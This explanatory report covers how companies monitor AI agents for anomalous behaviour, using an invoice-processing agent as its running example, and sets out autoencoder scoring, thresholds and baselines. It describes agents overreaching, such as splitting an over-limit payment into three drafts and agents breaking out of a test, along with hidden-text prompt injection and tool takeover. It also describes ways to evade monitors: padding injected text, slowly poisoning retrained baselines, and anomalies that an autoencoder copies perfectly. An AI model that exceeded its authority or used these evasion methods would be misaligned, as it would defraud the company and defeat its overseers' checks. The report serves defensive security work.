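# Monitoring AI agents for anomalous behaviour in company systems: autoencoders, reinforcement learning and detection time

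## What an agent monitor does and what it looks for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using software tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Companies now give agents their own logins and let them work for long stretches without a person approving each step. An agent monitor is a separate program that reads the record of what an agent did and raises an alert when the behaviour looks wrong. Some monitors check the record against a list of forbidden acts. Others learn from past records what the agent normally does and raise an alert when it departs from that.

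The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines agents in much the same way. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions", sometimes with little or no human oversight. This discretion is why companies need to monitor agents. A company can tell from a payroll script's code what the script will do every month, but it cannot tell from an agent's code what the agent will do with the next email.

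### The invoice agent and how it goes wrong

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent to process about 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent handles each invoice in a separate run, which ordinarily contains three tool calls (requests to outside software). In these calls, it reads the attachment to get the supplier's name and the amount, queries the supplier database for the bank account on file, and drafts a payment, all under its own credentials. A clerk releases the drafts in one batch each evening and seldom opens the invoices behind them.

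An outsider can manipulate this agent because it reads text that strangers write. For example, a fraudster might send an invoice with white text on a white page, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. If the model follows that instruction, the money goes to the fraudster. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives a clear test for identifying it: text that an agent meets during its work may supply facts that the existing task needs, but it may not add operations or recipients that the user never authorised. Under this test, the agent may use the invoice to find out how much the company owes, but not to add a payee. Blocking everything in the invoice would not work, because the agent needs it to do its job.

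Manipulation can also come through the agent's tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The agencies call the agent a "confused deputy". In the audit log, the attacker's actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection.

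An agent can malfunction without being attacked. The invoice agent may misread a decimal point, or invent a supplier number when the database does not respond. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how a small coordination fault in a larger system can make several agents pass ambiguous subtasks back and forth until the traffic strains the system. Some of these agents can then produce false outputs that the next agents accept as true.

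An agent can also overreach, which means exceeding its authority while pursuing its assigned task. Suppose the invoice agent may draft payments of up to €10,000 and receives an invoice for €27,000, so it drafts three payments of €9,000. Nobody attacked the agent, and it made no factual error. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber attributes such behaviour to systems that optimise for finishing the task and do not reliably understand limits that an employee would take for granted. Andy Piazza of Palo Alto Networks told the French trade outlet ChannelNews that agents seem to copy the shortcuts that engineers and administrators take every day, often against company policy. The agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arguably overreached too.

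These causes probably leave different traces. Malfunction tends to produce obvious signs, such as retries and loops. An attacker has good reason to make a manipulated run look ordinary, and overreach can look like diligence.

### Why permission checks miss some of it

The usual defence is a guard that checks each tool call against the agent's permissions. It allows all three drafts of the split invoice because each is below the limit.

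Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on AI agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. They gave a live agent, running on the open-weights model Qwen3-30B, a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible but the user had consented to only a limited total. With no guard, the agent exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that screened each action against the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, which is no measurable improvement. With a guard that kept a running total, it never did, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the total in 60 unguarded runs. Checking actions one at a time therefore always leaves this gap, but how often an agent exceeds the total depends on the model.

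The running-total guard worked because somebody had written down the limit. A company should write such rules where it can, because a learned monitor is unlikely to do better. The case for learning normal behaviour is that it may catch problems nobody thought to write a rule against.

Pandey and colleagues also describe a worse failure, which appears only when runs are compared. A scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal which slots are free but not why the others are busy. In one run, a busy block is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run with the same free slots, the busy block is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference between them leaks information because the choice depends on why the block is busy, which the assistant should not have used.

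They prove that a monitor which reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of these leaks, whatever method it uses. Each run complies with the policy on its own, so flagging any of them would be a false alarm. Tests in which nine language models judged the example step by step were consistent with this. Eight blocked it in none of 30 trials, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked it in 3, close to its rate on harmless runs. When the same models could compare the two runs, eight flagged the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

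The proof does not rule out that a detector of unusual behaviour could catch the leak, but the detector would also have to flag some compliant runs, as such detectors do. The leak may also be rare in practice. The same study looked for it in 80 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no cases.

### Agents as insiders

Companies have long faced the risk that their own staff will misuse valid credentials, and many security departments now put AI agents in the same category. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey by the vendor Trellix in which 78% of 600 security chiefs include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. The comparison is a good one as far as access goes, because an attacker who controls an agent can use its legitimate access to steal data while the agent appears to work normally.

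Software for detecting human insider threats records when and from where people log in and which applications they open, and flags departures from each person's habits. Some of these checks also apply to AI agents. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ says he would still ask whether an agent is trying to access unusual resources or attempting operations that make no sense for its role. An invoice agent that opens personnel files, for example, is doing both.

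Staff habits are a poor guide to how agents behave. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security chief at Exabeam (which sells behaviour-monitoring software), points out that activity at 3 am is suspicious in an employee but not in an agent, and that an agent may touch dozens of services within seconds during one ordinary task. Rules tuned on the accounts staff would flag the invoice agent every night. Agents are also less regular than their repetitive work suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions, and an owner can widen an agent's job from one day to the next. It therefore makes sense to compare each agent with its own past behaviour. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view of security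 practice in general among respondents to NIST's request, who said that the established principles still apply but need adapting.

### Monitoring agents is not the same as defending networks with AI

Research on AI agents and anomaly detection is of two quite different kinds. In one, AI watches computer networks for intruders. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) covers many such systems, in which AI agents watch for threats, sort alerts and respond to attacks. In the other, a monitor watches the AI agents themselves.

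Vendors mix two subjects, securing AI agents and using them for security. In Computer Weekly's interview *Exabeam*, the vendor's AI chief describes a product whose agents investigate threats for human analysts, and also argues that companies should treat agents as insider threats. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) separates the subjects in its subtitle, as "self-security" and "empowered cybersecurity".

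Studies of network and device monitoring are easy to confuse with studies of agent monitoring because the methods look alike. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026), for example, uses an autoencoder, reinforcement learning and review by a language model to monitor network traffic. Its autoencoder takes in eight numbers for each flow of data between machines, whereas an agent's run is a sequence of text and tool calls of no fixed length. A good detection rate on traffic is therefore very little evidence that the method would work on the invoice agent. The quickest way to tell the two kinds of study apart is to check whether the detector takes in packets and device readings or prompts and tool calls.

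Of the two, agents have been studied much less. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, found no work in its corpus that directly addressed anomaly detection while an agent runs. The closest it found was work on monitoring tool use. The review slightly understates what exists, as two 2025 systems described below show.

### The parts of a monitor

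A monitor first stores a trace of each run, the ordered list of prompts, outputs, tool calls and their results. The invoice agent's trace contains the text of the attachment, the query and its answer, and the drafted payment.

Next the monitor computes an anomaly score from the trace. The score measures how far the run departs from the baseline, a statistical description of the agent's normal behaviour. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of methods for analysing computer logs in general, finds that many studies follow the same steps. They split the log into sessions or windows, encode each one in a form that a model can process, and compute a score. One common way to compute it is with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

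Somebody has to set the threshold score above which the monitor raises an alert. *CyberForce* (2023), which protected small networked devices rather than AI agents, used a typical method. It recorded each device for eight days free of attacks, trained a detector on 80% of that data, and ran the detector on the remaining 20%. It then set the threshold at the average error on those held-out samples plus 2.5 standard deviations.

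A response policy maps what the monitor finds to an action, such as letting the run continue, asking a person, or revoking the agent's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring by rules or behavioural baselines that can trigger "alerts or pauses". In an accounts department, a pause may prevent the loss of a large payment, but a false alert will make a few payments late.

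Measuring a detector's performance involves four basic quantities. Recall is the share of harmful runs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a harmful run. The base rate is the share of all runs that are harmful. Researchers often add AUROC, which summarises how well the detector's scores rank harmful runs above harmless ones.

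Precision, the share of the clerk's alerts that matter, depends heavily on the base rate, so it can be low even when a detector's recall and false positive rate are good. Say that 10 of the month's 10,000 invoices lead to harmful runs and that the detector flags 8 of them, a recall of 80%. If the scores of harmless runs followed a bell curve, a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations above the average would flag about 0.6% of them, or about 62 runs. The clerk would then get 70 alerts, of which 8 matter, for a precision of about 11%.

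### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Designers usually train such detectors on normal runs alone, partly because harmful examples are scarce. The accounts department has thousands of ordinary runs and may have no recorded fraud. A few old frauds would be of limited use, because the next fraudulent invoice will be different. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) offers further support for this approach, reporting that existing guard models, which mostly learned from harmful examples to spot unsafe messages, do poorly on whole agent runs.

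*TraceAegis* (2025), which monitors AI agents, instead derives rules of normal tool use from past traces. It then checks whether each stretch of a new run has appeared before and whether it meets the rules' conditions.

A detector of this kind learns to recognise unusual behaviour, but the company cares about harm. *LumiMAS* (2025), another system that monitors AI agents, explicitly assumes that failures will show up as abnormal behaviour, either in how the agents run or in what they write. The assumption seems reasonable for malfunctions but is much weaker for manipulation, where behaviour can be harmful without being unusual, or the reverse.

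Anomaly scores can rise sharply when nothing is wrong, for example when a supplier replaces its billing software and sends 300 corrected invoices at three in the morning, in a layout the agent has never processed. An attack, on the other hand, may not stand out. When the agent processes the invoice with the hidden line about a change of bank, it reads the attachment, queries the database and drafts a payment for a typical amount, in the typical order. Only the account number is wrong, and account numbers differ between suppliers anyway. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an even harder case, in which a planted document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point.

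Written definitions of harm show that an unusual action is not necessarily a harmful one. *StepGuard* (2026) classifies an AI agent's action as unsafe when it follows injected intent, relies on untrusted information, exceeds the authorised scope or materially advances a harmful workflow. Using a sensitive tool is not automatically unsafe, and how often the agent has taken the action before is not one of the criteria.

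A learned monitor can still catch the hidden line, but only if its record includes the facts that separate an authorised payment from an unauthorised one. Here those are the account that the database returned and the account that the agent put in the draft. If the company logs only tool names and call times, the monitor cannot distinguish the fraudulent run from an honest one.

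## Recording agent activity and defining normal behaviour

The invoice agent leaves records in four places: the framework that runs it, the gateway its tool calls pass through, the computer it runs on, and the network. Each records a different part of the run, and only some can record the two account numbers that reveal the fraud.

### Where to record an agent

The agent framework is the software that sends prompts to the language model, receives its replies and carries out the tool calls in them. Everything the model reads or writes goes through the framework, so it can keep the fullest record of a run, including the hidden line in the invoice. LumiMAS has its own logging layer for this purpose. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software records its own activity, offers a common format in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. It divides a run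 into spans, timed entries for single operations such as a model call or a tool call. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing such records, requires each span to carry the agent's name, the type of operation and an identifier for the conversation.

TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, notes that recording the text itself is opt-in under these conventions, which are still in development. A company that keeps the default settings may therefore have a record of the three tool calls but not of either account number. There are good reasons to leave the text out, since prompts contain personal and commercial data. Help Net Security reports that in the Trellix survey of security chiefs, the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, at 46%.

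A gateway is a server that passes requests from agents to their tools. It can read those requests because many tools now share a format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The program running the agent acts as a client, and each tool provider runs a server. To draft a payment, the client sends the server a short structured message containing the method ("tools/call"), the tool's name and its arguments, which here are the payee's account and the amount. The database's answer comes back by the same route. A gateway that stores whole messages therefore has both account numbers, but not the user's prompt or a record of anything the agent did without MCP.

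Under the protocol's July 2026 version, each request must now carry its method and tool name in headers, so a gateway can route and authorise requests without opening the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can count calls from these headers, but it has to open the body to log the account number. The new version also dropped the session identifier that tied a client's requests together. In its place, it standardised the names of the fields that link a tool call to the application that started it and to whatever the server calls next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can reassemble a run from these fields if every program along the way passes them on.

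A sensor on the host computer records processes, files and connections, whichever framework the agent uses. It also records the side effects of scripts the agent runs, while a framework might log only the commands. But it doesn't record the instruction that led to a file write, so a payment file looks the same whether the agent was following the clerk's instructions or the fraudster's. It can also be unclear which agent acted. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* gives a software company's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team might see the traffic but struggle to identify the agent, particularly if it existed for a single job or ran several layers deep in another process.

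Network records show addresses, times and volumes, but encryption usually hides the rest. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends a service that searches network-flow, domain-lookup and cloud-access logs for signs such as calls from an unexpected region or contact with a known malicious address. This would help detect the invoice agent sending files to a stranger's server, but not the changed bank account, because the fraudulent draft goes to the same payment system as every legitimate one.

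### Turning one run into numbers

Most learned detectors need each run to be represented as numbers. In the fraudulent run, for example, the agent reads a 1,900-character attachment and queries the database, which returns an account ending in 3021. The agent then drafts a payment of €4,200 to an account ending in 7788. The run takes nine seconds.

The simplest way to convert a run into numbers is to count each type of action. One read, one query and one draft become (1, 1, 1), to which the monitor can add the duration, the error rate or the average length of the tools' answers. The split invoice from the previous section stands out because its three drafts give (1, 1, 3), but the fraudulent run has the same numbers as an honest one. Counts also leave out the order of events, so an agent that drafts the payment before looking up the supplier still gets (1, 1, 1).

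Recording the calls as a sequence (read, query, draft) preserves their order but not their arguments. To capture the arguments too, the monitor can pass the text of each step through a language encoder, which turns it into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Two payment drafts that differ only in the last digits of the bank account number will probably have almost the same embedding, so embeddings are a poor way to tell accounts apart.

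Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, compared these representations for monitoring AI agents on 12,536 synthetic agent runs, some of them hijacked. Their detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as normal runs, so the results show how much usable information each representation carries but are weaker evidence about baselines learned from normal runs alone. Ten general features, such as the length of the run and of the tool outputs, gave an AUROC of 0.830, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding counts of calls to each tool raised it to 0.879. A network given the order of the calls and the ten features reached 0.936, and one given embeddings of every step reached 0.998.

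A company should not simply embed all recorded agent activity, because a detector trained on embeddings may not work on new data. When Abbasi and colleagues applied the embedding detector to recorded runs from a different benchmark, its AUROC fell to 0.481, no better than guessing. The other trained detectors also failed this test. The synthetic runs contained stock phrases that differed between harmless and hijacked runs, and a detector that reads text can learn those phrases instead of what a hijack looks like.

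The general features were also vulnerable, because much of their signal came from the length of the tools' outputs, which an attacker can control by planting text in them. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted text cut the recall of the detector that used tool counts and general features from 77% to 3%. The study measured only how the padding changed the scores, not whether the padded attacks would still have fooled the agent.

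For the invoice agent, the most useful number may be a hand-designed one that is 1 if the account in the draft matches the account from the database and 0 if it does not. The company could also block every mismatch with a rule.

The monitor also needs a rule for where one piece of behaviour ends and the next begins. The natural unit for the invoice agent is a run, which may have three calls or, after a few retries, nine. Models that take inputs of a fixed size need short runs padded and long ones cut. Fixed windows of calls avoid this but don't line up with runs. A window of two calls never contains both the read and the draft, while a window of 20 mixes six or seven invoices, so one odd draft changes the average less. For agents that work for days without a clear break, there is little choice but to use fixed windows. *TraceAegis*, which monitors agents, divides runs into recurring stretches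 of work called stable execution units. These fit the work better than fixed windows, but according to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), the method needs labelled templates for each scenario.

Window length can greatly affect how well a detector works. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, tested detectors on server measurements and web traffic, not on AI agents or network intrusions. One detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82 when it processed the server data in one long stretch and 0.05 when it processed the same data a day at a time. Window length did not affect an autoencoder in the same experiment.

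### Which baseline to compare with

A baseline can describe one agent, all agents with the same role, or all runs of the same task. AWS recommends a baseline for each agent, because using the same thresholds for every agent produces either false alarms or missed detections. It also suggests measuring different things depending on the agent's job, such as outgoing emails and look-ups across customers for a customer-support agent, or the commands a coding agent executes.

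Agents that run rarely don't produce enough history to set a reliable threshold. A threshold that flags 0.6% of harmless runs would flag about three in 500, which is too few to set it reliably. The invoice agent produces 500 runs in a day and a half, but an agent that runs 20 times a month needs more than two years, by which time its job will probably have changed.

Pooling agents by role produces a baseline sooner than building one for each agent. If a group has twelve subsidiaries with an invoice agent each, it can combine their records. The pooled baseline defines normal behaviour more loosely, so a payment of €40,000 may be routine for the group but unheard of in its smallest subsidiary. A baseline for each task is tighter, since it separates ordinary invoices from tasks such as the year-end reconciliation. But the monitor then has to identify which task each run belongs to, and a year-end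 task supplies only one example a year. Most companies would probably do best to start with baselines by role and move to separate ones for agents that have enough runs.

An agent created for one job and deleted 30 seconds later has no history from which to build a baseline, so the monitor has to compare it with other agents that had the same role or task. Agents that use an employee's login are even harder to monitor, because the log records their actions under the employee's name. A baseline built from that log combines a person who works office hours with a program that may query a database at any time, so almost any action looks normal. Defining normal behaviour therefore requires giving each agent its own identity, or at least recording its name with each action.

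### When normal behaviour changes

Normal behaviour also changes without any attack, a change statisticians call drift. Suppose the invoice agent's new model version checks the supplier database twice before every draft. Every run now gives (1, 2, 1), and the clerk may find hundreds of alerts the next morning about a harmless extra check. An edited prompt can have the same effect, for example by asking for an explanation with each payment.

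New tools are a particular problem for detectors that depend on tool names. Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names at test time, as if every tool were new to the detector, and the false-positive rate of the network that read call order rose from 4.5% to 74%. When they replaced a random fifth of the tool names with an "unknown" marker during training, the rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid, although the detector still ranked runs less well as they hid more.

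The usual response to other kinds of drift is to retrain the baseline, either on a schedule or when a second program detects that the data have changed. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared both approaches with never retraining, using weekly periods for web traffic and daily periods for servers. They also compared training on the whole history with training on a sliding window, which drops old data as new data arrive. The table gives their autoencoder's F1 scores.

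| Retraining | Web traffic | Server measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| When drift is detected, whole history | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| When drift is detected, sliding window | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| On a schedule, whole history | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| On a schedule, sliding window | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Retraining on a schedule with only recent data (a sliding window) did best on both, possibly because the drift detector missed some changes. The gains are modest, however, and the sliding window did not suit every method. On web traffic, the score of a detector based on frequency patterns fell from 0.25 to 0.19 when it was retrained without older data.

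Changes in an agent's behaviour are easier to anticipate than changes in server load, because the company running the agent causes many of them itself. It knows when it edits a prompt or adds a tool, and can retrain the detector then without waiting for a statistical test. It could also establish a baseline before the new version goes live by running a few thousand old invoices through it with payments switched off. Changes by the model's provider are harder to anticipate, but recording the model's name with each call helps to date them.

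Each retraining also risks teaching the autoencoder that harmful behaviour is normal. The experiment above avoided this because the researchers knew which data points were anomalies and removed them from the training data. The accounts department cannot do the same because it does not know which of last month's runs were fraudulent.

The damage from one bad run in the training data depends on how the company sets the threshold. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues set the autoencoder's threshold at the highest error in the training data. If legitimate invoices score up to 0.8 and one unnoticed fraud scores 2.4, the threshold becomes 2.4, and similar frauds pass from then on. One bad run among 10,000 would hardly change a threshold based on the average and spread of the scores, as in CyberForce. An attacker who starts with small deviations and lets each retraining absorb them would still shift it.

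Sliding windows increase the risk of learning fraud as normal behaviour, since after a month of undetected fraud a one-month window contains no run from before the fraud began. The company can keep a fixed set of reviewed runs in the training data and leave out any run with an open alert. It can also wait before training on new runs. A supplier whose money went elsewhere will usually complain within weeks, so runs that are two months old are safer to learn from than yesterday's, but they are also two months out of date. These measures don't help if the agent was already overreaching when the company made its first recording.

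### How many companies have a baseline

The best-known figures come from a survey published in November 2026 by the security firm Abnormal AI, in which 46% of security professionals rated themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. The 525 respondents all worked at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and nobody tested their baselines to check these self-ratings. According to ITPro's *Abnormal AI taps new CMO in fresh growth drive*, the firm sells behavioural monitoring and launched an AI security suite in September, so it has an interest in the result.

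Press reports of the survey seem to contradict each other. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, says the 46% cannot establish safe baselines, which is a little stronger than a poor self-rating. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, but also that 87% of security teams have baselining mostly or comprehensively in operation. The 43.6% may come from a separate question about obstacles. The 87% covers baselining of users and systems in general, so a company can qualify by profiling its staff's logins. Help Net Security reports that 76% of respondents keep baselines for logins but only about half do for AI agents.

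The answers are therefore compatible. Most large firms say they use baselines, about half say they have them for agents, and nearly half think they are bad at it. It is stranger that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at the same task, leaving only about 14% in between. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of a few well-documented agents and others of hundreds they could not list. Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI told IT Brew that companies lack a good inventory of their agents. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that only 23% of the more than 1,600 IT and security leaders surveyed by another vendor, Rubrik, claimed full visibility of the agents they run. Rubrik thought even that figure was probably too high.

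## How an autoencoder scores unusual behaviour

An autoencoder compresses each run through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. It tends to reconstruct runs that resemble its training data more accurately than other runs, so the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score. Engineers used the method long before companies had AI agents, and most of the evidence on how it works and fails comes from images, machine sensors, particle physics and internet routing. LumiMAS and a few other systems have since applied it to AI agents.

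### Encoder, bottleneck and decoder

Suppose the monitor describes each run of the invoice agent by four features: the rate of tool calls, the number of distinct tools, the amount of data read and the number of external domains contacted. It standardises each feature by subtracting its average over past runs and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 0 is then average, and a value of 4 is four standard deviations above average.

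An encoder turns these four numbers into fewer, say two. Engineers call the shorter list the code, and the layer that holds it the bottleneck. A decoder then turns the code back into four numbers. If x is the original run, x̂ the rebuilt copy and d the number of features, the reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between them:

E(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average of E over the training runs. The networks can be small. The one in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025), a particle-physics study, had eight inputs, a bottleneck of six numbers and 534 adjustable weights. The physicists trained it on 70% of 47,000 simulated particle jets and stopped when the error on a separate 15% no longer improved.

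Two numbers cannot store four independent values, so the network has to rely on patterns in the training data. If the agent usually reads more data when it makes more calls, one number in the code can represent both. A run with few calls and a lot of data breaks this pattern, and the decoder reconstructs it with an amount of data closer to the usual. *Estimation of Dimensions Contributing to Detected Anomalies with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) points out that a check on each feature separately misses such broken relationships between features.

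The table shows invented figures for an ordinary run and an unusual one.

| Feature | Ordinary run | Rebuilt copy | Unusual run | Rebuilt copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call rate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Distinct tools | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Data read | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Outside domains | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Every feature of the ordinary run is off by 0.1, so the run's error is 0.01. In the unusual run, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.01, 6.25 and 6.25, which average to an error of 3.13.

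### Setting the threshold

An error of 3.13 doesn't mean that the unusual run is 313 times as likely to be harmful as the ordinary one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning (not in language-model agents), warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) says that the error alone does not define a coherent boundary between normal and anomalous data.

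The usual way to set the threshold is to keep some normal runs out of training, score them, and take a high percentile of their errors. Suppose the company holds out 2,000 invoices and the 99th percentile of their errors is 0.09, so 20 of them score higher. With the threshold at 0.09, the ordinary run passes and the unusual one raises an alert. The runs must be held out because a network usually copies its training data a little better than new data, so a threshold based on training errors would produce more false alerts than planned.

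Setting the threshold at a percentile approximately fixes the false-positive rate. If future runs resemble the held-out ones, about 1% of harmless runs will exceed the threshold, or about 100 false alerts in a month of 10,000 invoices. With only 2,000 held-out runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) describes the same approach in radar, where engineers choose the reconstruction-error threshold to meet a prescribed probability of false alarm.

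A percentile is also safer than CyberForce's rule of 2.5 standard deviations above the average, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution. CyberForce's rule has a false-positive rate of 0.6% only if the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Squared errors do not, because they cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail. If the four differences were independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the rule would flag about 2.6% of invoices, or 260 a month.

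Recall cannot be estimated from the percentile, because no harmful runs were used to calculate it. *The Blind Spot of BGP Anomaly Detection* (Adebayo, 2025) shows how low recall can be, although it studied the messages that internet routers exchange about routes, not AI agents. Its autoencoder, with a threshold at the 99th percentile of errors on held-out normal data, flagged 98% of the sequences in an artificial storm of messages. It flagged only 0.8% of the sequences from the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, and none from the Slammer worm of 2003 or the Moscow blackout of 2005.

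Adebayo attributes the zero recall on two events to routers that stopped transmitting, which filled the record with values near zero that the autoencoder copied almost perfectly. An invoice agent that crashes after its first call, or skips the supplier check, might produce a similarly simple record. The evidence is thin because one independent researcher tested one model, and the way he prepared the data could partly explain a recall of exactly zero. The errors in both events were below the median for normal traffic, so a second threshold for suspiciously low errors might have caught them.

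A company that can estimate the cost of missed frauds and false alerts could use those costs to set the threshold, or let a program learn the threshold through reinforcement learning.

### Scoring the order of steps

Like simple counts of calls, the four features leave out the order of the steps. They can also hide a group of events that are harmless individually. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Chalapathy and Chawla, 2019) calls such a group a collective anomaly, such as repeated card payments of $75, each of which would look ordinary alone. The invoice agent's three drafts of €9,000 are also a collective anomaly.

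*LSTM-based Encoder-Decoder for Multi-sensor Anomaly Detection* (2016) describes an autoencoder for sequences, designed for machine sensors. Its encoder is a recurrent network, which reads one step at a time and updates a running summary. The summary after the last step becomes the code, and it has the same length however many steps there were. The decoder starts from the code and rebuilds the sequence backwards, using each step it has rebuilt to help produce the next. The training loss adds up the squared differences over every step t and every feature i:

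L = Σₜ Σᵢ (xₜᵢ − x̂ₜᵢ)²

Since each step gets its own score, an investigator can see where in the run the trouble started.

Tool names are not numbers, so the decoder usually assigns a probability to every possible tool at each step. The loss for that step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the tool the agent used. If the decoder gives "query the database" 98% as the second call and the agent does query the database, the step adds 0.02 to the loss. If the agent instead drafts a payment, which the decoder gave 1%, the step adds 4.6. A run with its calls in the wrong order would therefore have a high loss.

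Long runs are harder to score. A fixed-length code can easily represent three calls, but a coding agent may make 400, and the decoder will probably rebuild those poorly even when nothing is wrong. Scoring a few calls at a time avoids this problem but can miss patterns that span the whole run.

### The variational version

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. The network draws a random value from that range and decodes it. *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* (2026), which tests a general method on data with 6 to 43 features, uses the standard loss. Rearranged slightly, it is:

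L = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution lies from a standard bell curve. For one number in the code, it is 0 when μ is 0 and σ is 1, and 4.5 when μ is 3 and σ is 1. The divergence term pulls the codes of normal runs towards a single cluster around zero. Designers can change its weight. *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge* (2021), a particle-physics benchmark, weights the copying error by 1 − β and the divergence by β, and notes that the decoder becomes useless when β is 1.

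The distance between a run's code and the centre of the cluster can serve as a second anomaly score. A run that the network copies well can then still trigger an alert if its code is far from the centre.

A variational autoencoder can also allow for features that vary more in some kinds of run than in others. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, score an input by its probability given the spread of values the model produces, instead of by the raw error. For example, the amount of data read may vary widely among invoices with many pages but hardly at all among one-page invoices. A difference of 1.0 is then much more unusual for a one-page invoice than for a long one, but the squared error is the same for both. An and Cho report that their score outperformed ordinary autoencoders, though later results are less encouraging.

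### Anomalies that the network copies perfectly

An example with two features and a bottleneck of one number shows the weakness of the whole approach. Let x be the number of database queries in a run and y the number of supplier records returned. Each query normally returns one record, so ordinary runs lie on the line y = x, at points such as (1, 1) or (3, 3). The encoder can average the two numbers, m = (x + y)/2, and the decoder can return (m, m), which reproduces every ordinary run without error.

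A run in which the database failed to respond three times lies at (3, 0). The code is 1.5, the copy is (1.5, 1.5) and the error is 2.25, so the monitor catches it. If the agent instead copies a large part of the supplier list, one record at a time, the run lies at (100, 100). The code is then 100, the copy is (100, 100) and the error is zero. Any threshold low enough to catch this run would also flag every ordinary run, because no run can have an error below zero.

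*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder, which only multiplies and adds, perfectly copies any point on the flat surface defined by its bottleneck, no matter how far that point is from the training data. Most modern networks are not linear, but many use units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Far enough from the training data, no further units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one there. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off at extreme values, are less prone to this problem, but they can still copy points between two clusters of normal data too well. A monitor trained on both ordinary invoices and year-end reconciliations might therefore fail to flag a strange mixture of the two.

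Bouman and Heskes then looked for the problem in a network trained on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched its two-number codes for ones with a low error and decoded one into an image that resembles none of the three digits. The network copied this image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47.

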